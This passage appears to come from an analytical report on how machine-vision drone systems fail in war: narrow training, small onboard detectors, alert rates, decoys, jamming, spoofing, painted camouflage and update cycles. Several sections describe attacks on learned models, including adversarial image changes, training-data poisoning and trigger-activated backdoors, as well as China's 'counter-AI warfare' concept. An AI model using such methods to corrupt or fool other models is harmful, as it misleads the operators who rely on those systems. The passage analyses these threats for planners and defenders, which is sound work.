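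One scenario reproduced the Palisades fire of January 2025 in California and was easy enough that random tactics contained 88 percent of the fires. The other was an invented fire in the Pyrenees, where random tactics contained 5.5 percent. Çetinkaya and colleagues trained one coordinator on Palisades, one on the Pyrenees and one on both, with 150,000 simulated fires each. They compared these coordinators with random tactics and with a fixed rule that sent the electric aircraft to protect water sources and the seaplanes to protect towns. They tested every coordinator on the same 1,000 fires in each scenario, and on another 1,000 on the Greek island of Salamis, where none had trained.

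| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades only | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Pyrenees only | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Both scenarios | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The coordinator trained on Palisades contained 98.1 percent of fires there but only 6.2 percent in the Pyrenees, where the fixed rule contained 7.5 percent. On Salamis it scored worse than random tactics. The coordinator trained on the Pyrenees lost little when it moved to Palisades, where it contained 95.5 percent. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that a poor choice of tactic seldom hurts the result in an easy scenario, so a coordinator that trains there has little opportunity to learn good ones.

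Training one coordinator on both scenarios removed the brittleness. With the same number of simulated fires, it matched each specialist on the scenario that specialist had trained on. Most of the benefit seems to come from including the hard scenario, the Pyrenees. On Salamis, replacing Palisades with the Pyrenees in training raised the score from 0.381 to 0.785, and using both raised it only to 0.824. The training schedule also mattered. A coordinator that trained on Palisades for the first half and the Pyrenees for the second averaged 0.467 across the two, below the Pyrenees specialist's 0.480, perhaps because the later training overwrote part of the earlier.

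Narrow training can cause the same problem within a single scenario. When every training fire in the Pyrenees started at the same point, the coordinator scored 0.927 on that fire but −0.069 when the starting point varied within an area of 4 km². Tests that only repeated the training fire would not have revealed this drop.

Broader training helped much less when the weather changed. Çetinkaya and colleagues trained all the coordinators in ordinary conditions, then tested them on days that were 5 °C hotter, with humidity 10 percentage points lower and wind 20 percent stronger. On Palisades, the coordinator with the broadest training fell from 0.973 to 0.380. Some of that loss is not due to brittleness, because fires in such weather are harder for any method to contain. The fixed rule also fell, from 0.853 to 0.148, and the trained coordinator's lead over the better of the two simple methods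 doubled, from 0.113 to 0.232. A planner who wants to measure brittleness should therefore test a simple alternative in the same new conditions and compare the two losses.

The simulation was also easier than a war, because the coordinator always had perfect information, the aircraft carried out every order and no enemy was trying to defeat them. Çetinkaya and colleagues trained only one coordinator for each arrangement in the main comparison, so their statistical tests cover variation between fires but not between training runs. The Palisades coordinator's performance fell too far for this to matter much, but the combined coordinator's small lead over the Pyrenees specialist could change if they repeated the training.

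### What a small drone can carry

Even before conditions change, the company's detector may perform worse than it does in its maker's laboratory demonstrations. A drone under jamming cannot send its images to a large computer, so the model has to run on board, within tight limits on weight and power. Steckler reports that the best detectors for such devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Larger drones can carry more computers and sensors, but the small expendable ones that dominate in Ukraine cannot.

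Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are false and how well its boxes fit the objects. A score of 40 therefore does not mean that a detector finds 40 percent of the objects. Similarly, the 30 percent figure does not mean that a detector that finds 90 vehicles in the laboratory will find 63 from a drone.

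Small detectors have improved slowly on this measure. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) compares versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, on a public collection of everyday photographs. The smallest model scored 37.3 in the 2023 version, 39.5 in the 2024 version and 39.8 in YOLO26. Over the same versions, its processing time per image on an ordinary processor fell from 80 to 39 milliseconds.

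Processing speed matters because the drone keeps moving between images. The detector in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) processes 24.3 images a second on a small Nvidia computer that draws 11.4 watts. Two faster models process 37.3 and 41.5 images a second but score 2.9 and 4.4 points lower. The usual minimum for a drone flying below 30 km/h is 20 images a second, and attack drones often fly much faster. At 100 km/h, for example, a drone travels 1.1 metres between images if the detector processes 24.3 images a second, and 4.4 metres if it processes 6.3.

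Power is less of an obstacle for a single small detector. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) reports a detector that processed 43.7 images a second on a drone computer limited to 10 watts. That computer would use at most about 3.3 watt-hours over a 20-minute flight. A larger model or a second sensor would need more power, and Steckler notes that the best methods of navigating without satellites combine several types of sensor.

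Better design can ease the trade-off between speed and accuracy. *MQCODet* (2026) describes a detector that finds pedestrians from the air in paired ordinary and thermal images. The detector scored 54.7 at 30.6 images a second, while a 2023 design on the same small computer scored 42.1 at 6.3 images a second. Steckler's 30 percent therefore reflects the designs of its time, and a planner should ask for current results on the exact computer the drone will carry. The planner still can't tell from those results how steeply the detector's performance falls in snow unless someone has tested it there.

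### Too few of the right pictures

The obvious remedy is to train the detector on snow, but the company's supplier may have no pictures of armoured vehicles in snow taken from the drones' altitude. Developers of self-driving cars can send out more cars to record more streets. Steckler reports that the robotaxi company Waymo has collected more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate. But armed forces can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side and in every season. Defense One points out that they may have many images from overhead and very few from other angles.

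Much of the data that militaries do have is hard to use. The Maven team had access to several years of drone video, but it was old footage stored in cupboards, and nobody could feed it into current systems. Volunteers from the armed services then labelled new images inconsistently, and some became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. According to Manson, the US agency that oversees part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. The manager of Project Linchpin, a US Army programme to supply AI to other Army programmes, said in 2024 that its data was unlabelled and "spread out all over the place".

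The number of images in a training set is a poor guide to its value. A ten-minute flight at 30 images a second produces 18,000 images, all showing the same road on the same afternoon. Modern War Institute (2026) notes that algorithms recognise finer details as they receive more data, but not indefinitely. A planner learns more from a list of the seasons, sensors, heights and vehicle types in the training data than from the number of images.

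Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones, for example by adding snow to a summer road, but somebody still has to check that a detector trained on artificial snow works in real snow. Adding training data can also fix one problem while creating others, which Steckler calls a "seesaw effect": after training on data from crashes, autonomous vehicles swerved so aggressively that they crashed more often.

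Supporters of broader training reply that brittleness comes mostly from narrow training data and will fade as the data becomes more varied. The firefighting results support this view for new places. Supporters also point to large pretrained models, which learn from hundreds of millions of varied images before anyone adapts them to a task. Such a model has already processed snow, fog and odd angles in pictures of other things, so a local clue such as the desert shadow should influence it less. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images and released in 2021, kept far more of its accuracy on sketches and unusual views than conventional classifiers did.

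This reply is convincing about the direction of the effect, but less convincing about how much protection a drone company would get. Unfamiliar weather still cut the best firefighting coordinator's score by more than half. In 2023 the US began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and its algorithms learned to recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson reports that their accuracy is still unsatisfactory. On a vessel with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking.

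The most capable models are the hardest to run on a drone. Steckler found in August 2026 that systems combining images with language-based reasoning were still largely confined to simulations and demonstrations, and that such models run far too slowly on drones to make decisions in battle. For now, large models are more useful on the ground, where they can help the company label the images used to train smaller ones.

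### From error rates to alerts

The company's search drones flag possible armoured vehicles, and a person reviews each alert. The share of alerts that are correct depends on the detection rate $d$, the false-alarm rate $f$ (the share of other objects that the detector wrongly flags) and the share $p$ of all objects that are targets:

$$\text{share of alerts that are correct}=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

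Suppose the drones see 1,000 objects in a day, including cars, lorries, sheds and wrecks. In familiar conditions, the detector finds 90 percent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other objects. In snow, detection falls to 60 percent and false alarms rise to 15 percent. All these figures are illustrative.

| Conditions | Targets among 1,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
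|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Familiar | 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Snow | 100 | 60 | 135 | 31% |
| Snow | 10 | 6 | 148.5 | 4% |

In familiar conditions, the share of alerts that are correct drops from 67 to 15 percent just because targets become rarer. The detector's error rates are unchanged, but there are now only 10 targets among 990 harmless objects. Snow then reduces the share to 4 percent, mainly because false alarms triple, while correct alerts fall by only a third.

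The reviewer's workload also grows. At 20 seconds per alert, the 58.5 alerts on a clear day with 10 targets take about 20 minutes to check. The 154.5 alerts in snow take more than 50 minutes and yield six real targets instead of nine.

If only the share of targets has changed, the commander can correct the detector's confidence herself. With 100 targets among 1,000 objects, there are two correct alerts for every false one. With 10 targets, the ratio of targets to other objects is 11 times lower (1 to 99 instead of 1 to 9), so she can expect 2/11, or about 0.18, correct alerts for every false one. That means about 15 percent of alerts are correct, as the table shows. She needs only a rough estimate of the new share of targets. She can't correct for snow this way until someone has measured the detection and false-alarm rates in snow.

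Published accuracy figures are seldom enough for this calculation. The 60 percent for Maven comes without a false-alarm rate, so we can't work out how many of its alerts were correct. A single accuracy figure can also mislead when targets are rare. With 10 targets among 1,000 objects, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99 percent accurate. The commander should ask the supplier for the detection and false-alarm rates under each set of conditions, and for the share of test objects that were targets.

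She can also improve the alerts without changing the software. If scouts report that the armour is using one stretch of the road, and the drones search only that stretch, they might see the same 10 targets among 100 objects instead of 1,000. The share of correct alerts in snow would rise from 4 to 31 percent, though the company would miss any vehicle that took another route. With 10 targets among 1,000 objects, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.9 percent for half its alerts to be correct, even if it still found 90 percent of the targets, and no supplier is likely to deliver that for snow by January.

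## Allowing for deception and countermeasures

An enemy who learns that the detector fails in snow will move vehicles when it snows, and can make smoke if the detector also fails in smoke. Error rates that a supplier measured in bad weather are therefore likely to be too low for operations against an enemy who is trying to make the detector fail.

Suppose a detector works in 19 of 20 equally common conditions and misses every vehicle in the twentieth (these figures are again illustrative). If only the weather determines the conditions, the company loses 5 percent of its detections, and the commander can plan on that average. But an enemy who can produce the twentieth condition at will can make the company lose all of them, so she has to identify the worst condition that the enemy could discover and would have the resources to create and maintain for long enough.

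An enemy may not need much skill to find a weakness in an autonomous system. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that the performance of AI can drop rapidly under variations that a person would expect to be irrelevant, which gives an enemy many simple things to try. The enemy also learns from each attempt. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" told Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, that some Russian drones turn back towards the last place with a stable signal when his unit jams them. His soldiers learned to switch the jammer on and off so that a drone flew back and forth until it ran out of fuel, a pattern that bad weather is very unlikely to produce.

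### A test with eight Marines

The best-known demonstration of such a search comes from Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a robotic system to detect people approaching a squad. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh, they tried to touch the robot without being detected.

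An AI camera system detected none of the eight Marines who tried to evade it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root, a DARPA official, explained that the system had learned to detect people walking. He adds in PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) that a human "would have easily seen through" the tricks.

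The test showed that ordinary Marines could find several gaps in the training data within a day, using whatever was at hand. Eight attempts are too few to establish a detection rate. Even if the attempts were independent, a system that detects 30 percent of disguised people would miss all eight about 6 percent of the time, and at least four of these Marines worked in pairs. The published accounts don't give the number of false alarms or the detection rate for Marines who walked up without disguise. They also don't mention a human sentry watching the same approach, so Root's comparison with a person is plausible but untested. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it indicates even less about 2026.

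### What each countermeasure does

The company has to expect more than cardboard boxes. Countermeasures differ in the function they disrupt and in how much the operator notices.

| Countermeasure | Function it mainly disrupts | What the operator sees | What reduces the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Search | An empty road | A second type of sensor, repeated passes |
| Decoys | Identification, damage assessment | A convincing target | A closer look, a limit on drones per target |
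| Jamming | Navigation, and everything that needs the link | A frozen picture or a lost position | A cable, onboard guidance, navigation by camera |
| False signals | Navigation, control | A plausible but wrong position, or a drone that stops obeying | Comparing independent position estimates, verifying commands |
| Altered images | Identification, sometimes guidance | No alert, or a confident wrong label | Thermal cameras, human review, retraining |
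| Corrupted training data | Any function the machine learned | Nothing unusual, possibly for months | Records of where data came from, a fallback that does not use the model |

Jamming is the easiest countermeasure to notice. The others are more dangerous in one respect, because an operator who sees nothing wrong has no reason to switch to a fallback.

### Concealment and decoys

Russian and Ukrainian forces use smokescreens, fake bunkers and cloaks that mask body heat from thermal sensors, according to Steckler. A well-hidden column looks the same on screen as an empty road, so a commander may read too much into a search that finds nothing. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a column is parked along one stretch, and her drones would normally find it 90 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that it is there falls to 9 percent. But if camouflage nets have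 cut the detection rate to 30 percent, the chance is still 41 percent.

Decoys have the opposite effect, since they give the operator something to find. In an article for Modern War Institute, two US officers supporting Ukraine describe how Ukrainian units build decoys of the Patriot, an American air defence system, from painted wood, metal and parts of broken equipment. A team stays nearby to move the fake radar and launchers around, and people tend to the wreckage after a strike so that Russian observers believe it hit something real.

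The decoys only have to look real from the height of a reconnaissance drone. Jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheaper drones with low-resolution video, which makes the decoys harder to spot. Closer study of the footage sometimes exposes a decoy, but by then the real unit has had time to fire or move.

Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using them. The two officers take this mismatch as a sign that the decoys work, although exaggerated claims for propaganda would also explain it. Better evidence comes from footage that Russian forces posted on Telegram celebrating destroyed Patriots. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that these turned out on closer inspection to be decoys.

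Decoys can also exhaust an opponent's weapons. Russia mixes unarmed foam and wooden drones into its air attacks, with lenses that make them look like armed drones on radar. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, puts their price below $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. He proposes judging a decoy by whether the enemy spends more to attack it than it cost, and by whether it gives its user freedom of action. The price comparison matters less for a company whose drones cost about $500 each, because an inflatable tank may well cost more than one of them. Its scarcer resources are time and drones ready to fly.

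Suppose 10 real armoured vehicles and 20 good decoys stand along the road, and the detector flags 90 percent of each. The reviewer can dismiss the sheds and civilian lorries, but not the decoys. That leaves nine real targets and 18 false ones, so two-thirds of the attacks will be wasted on decoys. A thermal camera that exposed half the decoys would raise the share of attacks on real vehicles from one-third to one-half, provided the extra check fits within the 45 seconds.

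The supply of decoys seems to be growing. Brüggmann (2026) reports in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* that China is delivering more and more inflatable models of military equipment to Russia. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes dummy weapons that Russian troops deliberately leave visible near real ones that are much better concealed. An unusually easy target is therefore a reason to search the area around it.

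Most of this evidence concerns radar or people looking at screens. Maurin, whose company sells decoys, says that his claim about their effect on automated classifiers is a proposal and "not an observed result". A detector trained on data that included confirmed examples of a type of decoy could even spot that type better than a tired analyst.

### Jamming, false signals and the return of the cable

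A jammer transmits radio signals that make it harder for a receiver to recover a message. Spoofing means sending a false message that the receiver accepts as genuine. For a time, Secret's unit exploited a command that told a drone to reconnect to its operator. The drone disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell. False satellite signals make a drone calculate the wrong position, though the operator's map may look normal. A second position estimate from the camera or motion sensors can reveal the mismatch, as long as the drone does not also use the satellite signal to correct that estimate.

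Jamming can affect a drone's mission without bringing the drone down. Secret showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps of Russian drones that had begun to detour around his unit's position. The longer route leaves them less range for the attack.

The enemy can also exploit the company's fallback rules. He can use a jammer to trigger any entry under "if the radio link fails" in its function table. The current rule forbids new attacks without a link, so jamming protects any vehicle that no pilot has locked on to. If the commander instead let drones choose targets when the link failed, the enemy would control when people dropped out of the decision, and he could jam the link near a village or beside a row of decoys.

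Many units have responded to jamming by using fibre-optic cables, which leave the pilot in control, instead of giving drones more autonomy. Ukraine's National Guard, for example, now uses cables on most of its drones, according to Vivdych's figures. Russia developed cable drones at the same time as machine vision. The Institute for the Study of War thinks this was probably an attempt to gain an advantage without waiting for machine vision to mature.

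Jamming can push designers towards more autonomy or back towards a pilot, depending on range, terrain and which technology is ready. Russia's Molniya drone has been adapted in both ways. The wreck that held a computer but no control antenna in July 2026 was a Molniya. In November, NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reported that Russian forces had increased their use of a version controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

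The choice also affects how well the company copes with other tricks. According to Steckler, some units that fly by radio have reduced their video resolution to avoid detection. A cable can carry a sharper picture, which should help a pilot recognise a plywood tank. With onboard guidance, a pilot who has lost the link cannot correct a mistake.

### Altered images

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began showing military trucks with white zebra stripes painted over the usual green, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). The War Zone found at least two patterns, one with fairly straight lines and one with swirling, leaflike shapes, and compared them to the tyres that Russia has laid on aircraft to confuse image-matching weapons. The paint often covers the wheels too.

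The painted stripes are meant to disrupt identification by causing distribution shift. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, explains in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that they push a truck "out of distribution", so that it no longer resembles the classifier's training images. Humphreys expects any particular pattern to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks.

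A detector that learns through retraining to associate stripes with military trucks may begin to flag striped barriers or awnings. How well the stripes work also depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drone combines an ordinary camera with a thermal one, according to an expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Paint may do little to hide a hot engine from a thermal camera.

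None of these accounts compares how often a detector finds striped and plain trucks, so the size of the effect is unknown. The paint could also make trucks easier to target. Humans were still flying battlefield drones remotely in July, according to UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), and a person may spot a zebra-striped truck more easily than a green one. Guidance modules that simply follow visual contrast might also hold their lock on it better.

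Stripes are a crude method. Researchers have also shown that an attacker who can study a model, or a similar one, can calculate changes that alter its output. A detector combines evidence from thousands of pixels, so changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a different answer. Such changes are harder to get right on a real vehicle than in a digital file, because distance, angle and light keep changing. With either method, the operator sees no alert or a wrong label with high confidence. Having a person review a sample of the images that raised no alert is one of the few ways to catch missed detections.

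### Corrupted training data and "counter-AI warfare"

An enemy can also interfere long before a drone takes off, by slipping false examples into the training data so that the model learns the wrong pattern. A more selective version of this attack, called a *backdoor*, leaves the model working normally until a particular trigger appears, so the model can pass every test that lacks the trigger. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that failures of military AI can be difficult to detect because nobody can fully audit how the models reach their outputs.

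The company could corrupt its own data by accident. If a crew destroys a wooden decoy and labels the footage as a strike on a real tank, the next version of the detector will train on a mislabelled decoy. A unit that retrains often on combat footage should therefore label a strike only after someone has checked the wreck, even though this slows retraining.

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), plan openly for attacks of this sort. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a PLA concept of "counter-AI warfare" with three targets:

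- *Data*: troops feed false or corrupted examples to the enemy, or change how a vehicle appears to cameras, radar and heat sensors.
- *Algorithms*: they use crafted inputs and unexpected manoeuvres that exploit a model's weak points.
- *Computing power*: they strike data centres and links, or flood the battlefield with electronic noise that ties up the enemy's computers.

In an exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert, the Blue side fired on what appeared to be Red's artillery. Red had set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of units and troops. Firing gave away Blue's positions, and the controllers later stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had lost more than half its firing units. The Red commander said the decoys had fooled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting.

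That account comes from the winning side of a staged exercise, and Blue's officers presumably believed the false picture too, so it doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the AI. There is even less evidence on corrupted training data. Defense One cites a 2024 study by PLA researchers that lists data pollution and backdoors as techniques, but it gives no case of either being used against a weapon in service. The company can reasonably treat decoys as a daily problem and corrupted data as a matter for its supplier. It should ask the supplier where the training images came from, who could change them, and what the drone does if the model becomes unreliable.

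In April 2025 the PLA's newspaper also warned that the PLA's own commanders could become dependent on technology. It proposed adding deception to simulations so that commanders could practise overruling bad advice. A PLA air force drone regiment had already mixed real and fake targets into its drills in August 2023.

### One deceived crew and one shared flaw

Deception also works on people, so keeping them in charge does not remove the problem. Before D-Day in 1944, according to Stars and Stripes, the Allies used inflatables, mock landing craft and invented radio messages to mislead German commanders about where the main landing would be. Maurin describes a smaller case near Pokrovsk in January 2025, when he pretended over the radio to be calling for help from a trench. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone filmed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker there to check, and his side learned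 who held the position.

Errors are likely to spread further among machines than among people. A decoy that deceives one drone's detector is likely to deceive every drone with the same software from the same angle, whereas if it deceives one drone crew, the crew next to it may still notice that the missiles are wooden and warn the others.

Suppose each of 100 drones fails independently 10 percent of the time. On average 90 work, and the number rarely strays far from that, because the standard deviation is only 3. Fewer than 80 work only if at least 21 fail:

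$$P(\text{at least 21 fail})=\sum_{k=21}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{100-k}\approx 0.0008$$

This is about one time in a thousand. If all 100 drones instead share a flaw, and the conditions that trigger it occur on 10 percent of missions, the average is still 90, but the company has either 100 working drones or none. The table also includes a fleet with two designs, 50 drones of each, whose flaws occur independently. All figures are illustrative.

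| Fleet of 100 drones | Average number working | Chance that fewer than 80 work | Chance that none work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 90 | 0.08% | Practically zero |
| One shared flaw | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| Two designs, each with its own flaw | 90 | 19% | 1% |

Using two designs makes a total failure ten times less likely, but it nearly doubles the chance of losing at least half the fleet. The second design is a clear improvement if the mission needs 40 drones, but if it needs 80, the company would be better off with one design unless it can buy spares.

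Real fleets usually fall somewhere between independent failures and one shared flaw. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two drones, the standard deviation of the number working is

$$\sqrt{100\times0.1\times0.9\times(1+99\rho)}$$

If each of 100 drones has a 10% chance of failing, the standard deviation of the number of failures is 3 when failures are uncorrelated ($\rho=0$) and 30 when the drones all fail or all work together ($\rho=1$). A correlation of just 0.1 raises it to almost 10. A supplier's average failure rate is therefore little help in judging the risk of many drones failing at once unless the commander also knows what they have in common. They may share software, a type of camera, a radio frequency or a map.

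The shared flaw is more dangerous against an enemy than the table suggests. The 10 percent figure is based on the trigger turning up by chance, but an enemy who has found the trigger will try to produce it on every mission. Independent failures, such as loose connectors, give an enemy much less to exploit.

Human errors can be correlated too. The deception before D-Day misled a whole command, and the company's crews may all trust the same mistaken scout. But each crew can question the report separately, and one that discovers it has hit a plywood decoy can radio the others that afternoon. A single correction can likewise repair every drone running the same software, if somebody notices the flaw and the supplier can fix it before the enemy has finished exploiting it.

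## Judging how quickly a system can adapt

A repair to the company's detector is most useful right after the enemy changes his methods, and much less useful once he changes them again. The commander therefore needs to know how long a repair takes, as well as how well the detector works today.

A system can adapt in three ways, at very different speeds. The machine may handle a new situation by itself within seconds. An operator may find a new way to use it, often within hours. Developers may change it, which can take days or years.

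Machines do the least adapting on their own. A guidance module that holds its height and course when the signal fails is following a response its designer wrote in advance. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, written for the Australian Army by West, Keene and colleagues, distinguishes between choosing from a fixed set of responses and adding a new one. They consider it unrealistic to expect a machine to adapt mid-fight with current technology, so they concentrate on changes between engagements.

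Operators can often respond sooner than developers. The Ukrainian soldiers who switched a jammer on and off until a drone ran out of fuel didn't have to modify it. Waymo's robotaxis also rely on people. Steckler reports that remote operators in the United States and the Philippines tell the cars how to get through difficult situations, but a jammed drone cannot receive such help.

Operators can adapt a system much less if its maker has locked the settings. West and colleagues describe an anti-drone jammer whose crew cannot change its frequency band, so it becomes useless once the enemy moves to another one. They also describe a NATO exercise in which technicians were freer to modify their equipment. After jamming cut the radio links to a unit's robotic vehicles, the technicians worked overnight to fit an optical link and radios on other frequencies, in time for the next day's mission.

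### The update cycle

When neither the machine nor its operator can cope, developers have to change the software. For a detector that learned from images, this means noticing the failure, collecting and labelling data about it, retraining and retesting the model, and distributing the new version. West and colleagues want armed forces to be able to produce, check and deploy an update within 24 to 72 hours. They find that Australia's forces can't yet do this at scale.

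*Noticing* that a system is failing is hard because it gives no alert when it misses a lorry. Even when crews know about a failure, their superiors may not hear of it. The US Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones in 2014 and kept the programme until 2025, even though some units had left the Shadows behind on combat deployments because they had better ways to watch the ground. Steckler, who served in a squadron that used the pairing, describes a culture that rewarded reports of success and gave junior leaders few ways to raise concerns.

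*Collecting* stalls when nobody saves the data or can get at it. An official cited by Steckler said that the US Navy captures only "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produce. An attack drone destroys its recordings when it explodes, so the company has only the pictures the drone sent back. Jamming may cut off the last few seconds, which would best explain a miss. Secrecy rules and incompatible computer systems can also keep the surviving footage from the developers.

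*Labelling* a small batch can be quick. If each image takes 30 seconds, for example, one person can label 500 in just over four hours. The work stalls when the images join a large unlabelled archive, like the one Project Linchpin's manager described, or when nobody available can tell a painted lorry from a decoy.

Retraining a model requires the earlier training images, the training software and a version of the model that developers can alter. A contract that covers only finished drones may leave all of these with the manufacturer. The unit then has to wait for the manufacturer even if its own programmers could make the repair in a day. Data rights therefore need to cover the training images as well as the code.

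A system is also easier to adapt if its software is modular, with parts that exchange data in a documented format. If the detector takes in images and returns labelled boxes in such a format, another firm can replace it without rewriting the navigation or guidance software. With a closed interface, only the manufacturer knows what a replacement might disrupt. In his chapter of Williams and Scharre's 2015 volume, Scharre argued that armed forces that build weapons over 20 or 30 years, often with proprietary technology, cannot keep pace with information technology. He cited a US general's complaint that the F-22 fighter entered service with computers too old for a child's games console.

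West and colleagues propose that the defence ministry keep control of the interface definitions and update tools, and standardise the drones' onboard computers so that one update can run on several types. But common interfaces do not guarantee that the drones will work together. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a hypothetical case in which two drones from different makers approach the same vehicle. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence. They can exchange these labels but have no rule for settling the disagreement. CNAS therefore recommends standards for how such systems behave towards each other, as well as for how they communicate.

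*Retesting* often involves the longest wait, because many armed forces require several rounds of certification even for a small change. West and colleagues propose that authorities approve certain changes in advance, within set limits. The company might be allowed to install a new detector after a fixed set of tests, but not to change the rule that a person decides on each attack.

*Distribution* depends on secure links, the size of the update and whether crews can install it themselves. During a gradual rollout, the fleet will contain two versions of the detector, which could disagree much like the drones in the CNAS example.

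### How Ukraine shortened the cycle

In mid-2022, Russian troops began using camouflage and decoys that confused the object recognition on small Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. According to West and colleagues, Ukrainian soldiers worked with volunteer programmers elsewhere to retrain the model on new images, and a software patch restored detection within days. West and colleagues give no detection rates from before or after the patch, so the case is better evidence of how quickly a model can be updated than of how well the update worked.

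Much of the speed probably came from direct contact between the people who saw the failure and those who could fix it. But patches made this way may reach the front without proper checks, and neighbouring units may end up with different versions.

Some firms have shortened the cycle by moving development closer to the fighting, where developers can see failures for themselves instead of waiting for reports. Steckler describes expensive American systems that struggled early in the war, and later successes by firms that developed and tested their products on the battlefield. Drones from companies backed by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, have flown thousands of missions in Ukraine.

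Ukraine's leaders were sometimes slow to adapt. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst whom Steckler interviewed, says that some at the highest levels initially resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, because they seemed low-tech. Demand from the front eventually overcame their doubts, but by then Russia had gained an early advantage.

### What a faster update is worth

Suppose the enemy changes his method every 8 weeks. Each change defeats the company's detector, and each update fully restores it. If $T$ is the time between changes and $U$ is the time from a change to the installed update, the detector is up to date for this share of the time:

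$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{U}{T}\right)$$

An update that takes 6 weeks leaves the detector up to date for 2 weeks out of 8, or 25 percent of the time. If the update takes 2 weeks, the detector is up to date 75 percent of the time. If it takes 8 weeks or more, the detector is never up to date, because the enemy has changed again by the time each update arrives.

Adaptation time runs from when the enemy changes his method, not from when the supplier begins work. The table shows how the same update might take the company 6 weeks or 2 weeks. All figures for the company are illustrative.

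| Stage | Slow cycle, days | Fast cycle, days | What saves time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 | 3 | Crews review a sample of images that raised no alert |
| Collect | 7 | 3 | Drones save footage in a format that developers can use |
| Label | 5 | 2 | A trained labeller works with the unit |
| Retrain | 3 | 1 | Developers already have the code, model and old images |
| Retest and approve | 12 | 4 | Authorities have approved some kinds of change in advance |
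| Distribute | 5 | 1 | Crews install the update themselves |
| Total | 42 | 14 | |

A new computer that cut retraining from three days to almost nothing would raise the share only from 25 to about 30 percent. Cutting retesting and approval from 12 days to 4 would raise it to 39 percent. A supplier that advertises overnight retraining may therefore be speeding up the stage that affects the share least.

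The calculation also helps the commander choose between robustness and flexibility. Suppose the detector finds 90 percent of vehicles when it is up to date and 30 percent when it isn't. If updates take 6 weeks, it finds 45 percent on average, and if they take 2 weeks, it finds 75 percent. A more robust detector that nobody can update, but that finds 60 percent whatever the enemy does, would be better than the detector with 6-week updates and worse than the one with 2-week updates. The two detectors would perform equally well on average if updates took 4 weeks.

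Real enemies do not change their methods on a fixed schedule. If changes came at random, on average every 8 weeks, and developers started work on each one immediately, the detector would be up to date for a fraction $e^{-U/T}$ of the time, where $U$ is the time an update takes and $T$ is the average time between changes. The detector would be up to date 78 percent of the time with 2-week updates and 47 percent with 6-week updates. Even with 8-week updates, it would be up to date 37 percent of the time, because some quiet periods would last much longer than 8 weeks.

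An enemy who knows the company's update time can do more damage by switching methods just as each update arrives. Faster updates make this harder, because the enemy must find a new effective method every two weeks instead of every six.

Updates also tend to cover only the tricks that the enemy has already used. West and colleagues argue that the Marines who fooled DARPA's detection system would have had less success on later days if developers had retrained it on the first day's failures. That is plausible for disguises the system had already seen, such as boxes and fir trees. But the Marines came up with several tricks in a single day, and retraining on images of those might not have prepared the system for the next one.

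### Repairs that cause new failures

The update may also break something that worked. Retraining a learned detector on pictures of striped lorries adjusts many of the numbers it also uses to recognise plain ones, so its performance on plain lorries can change too.
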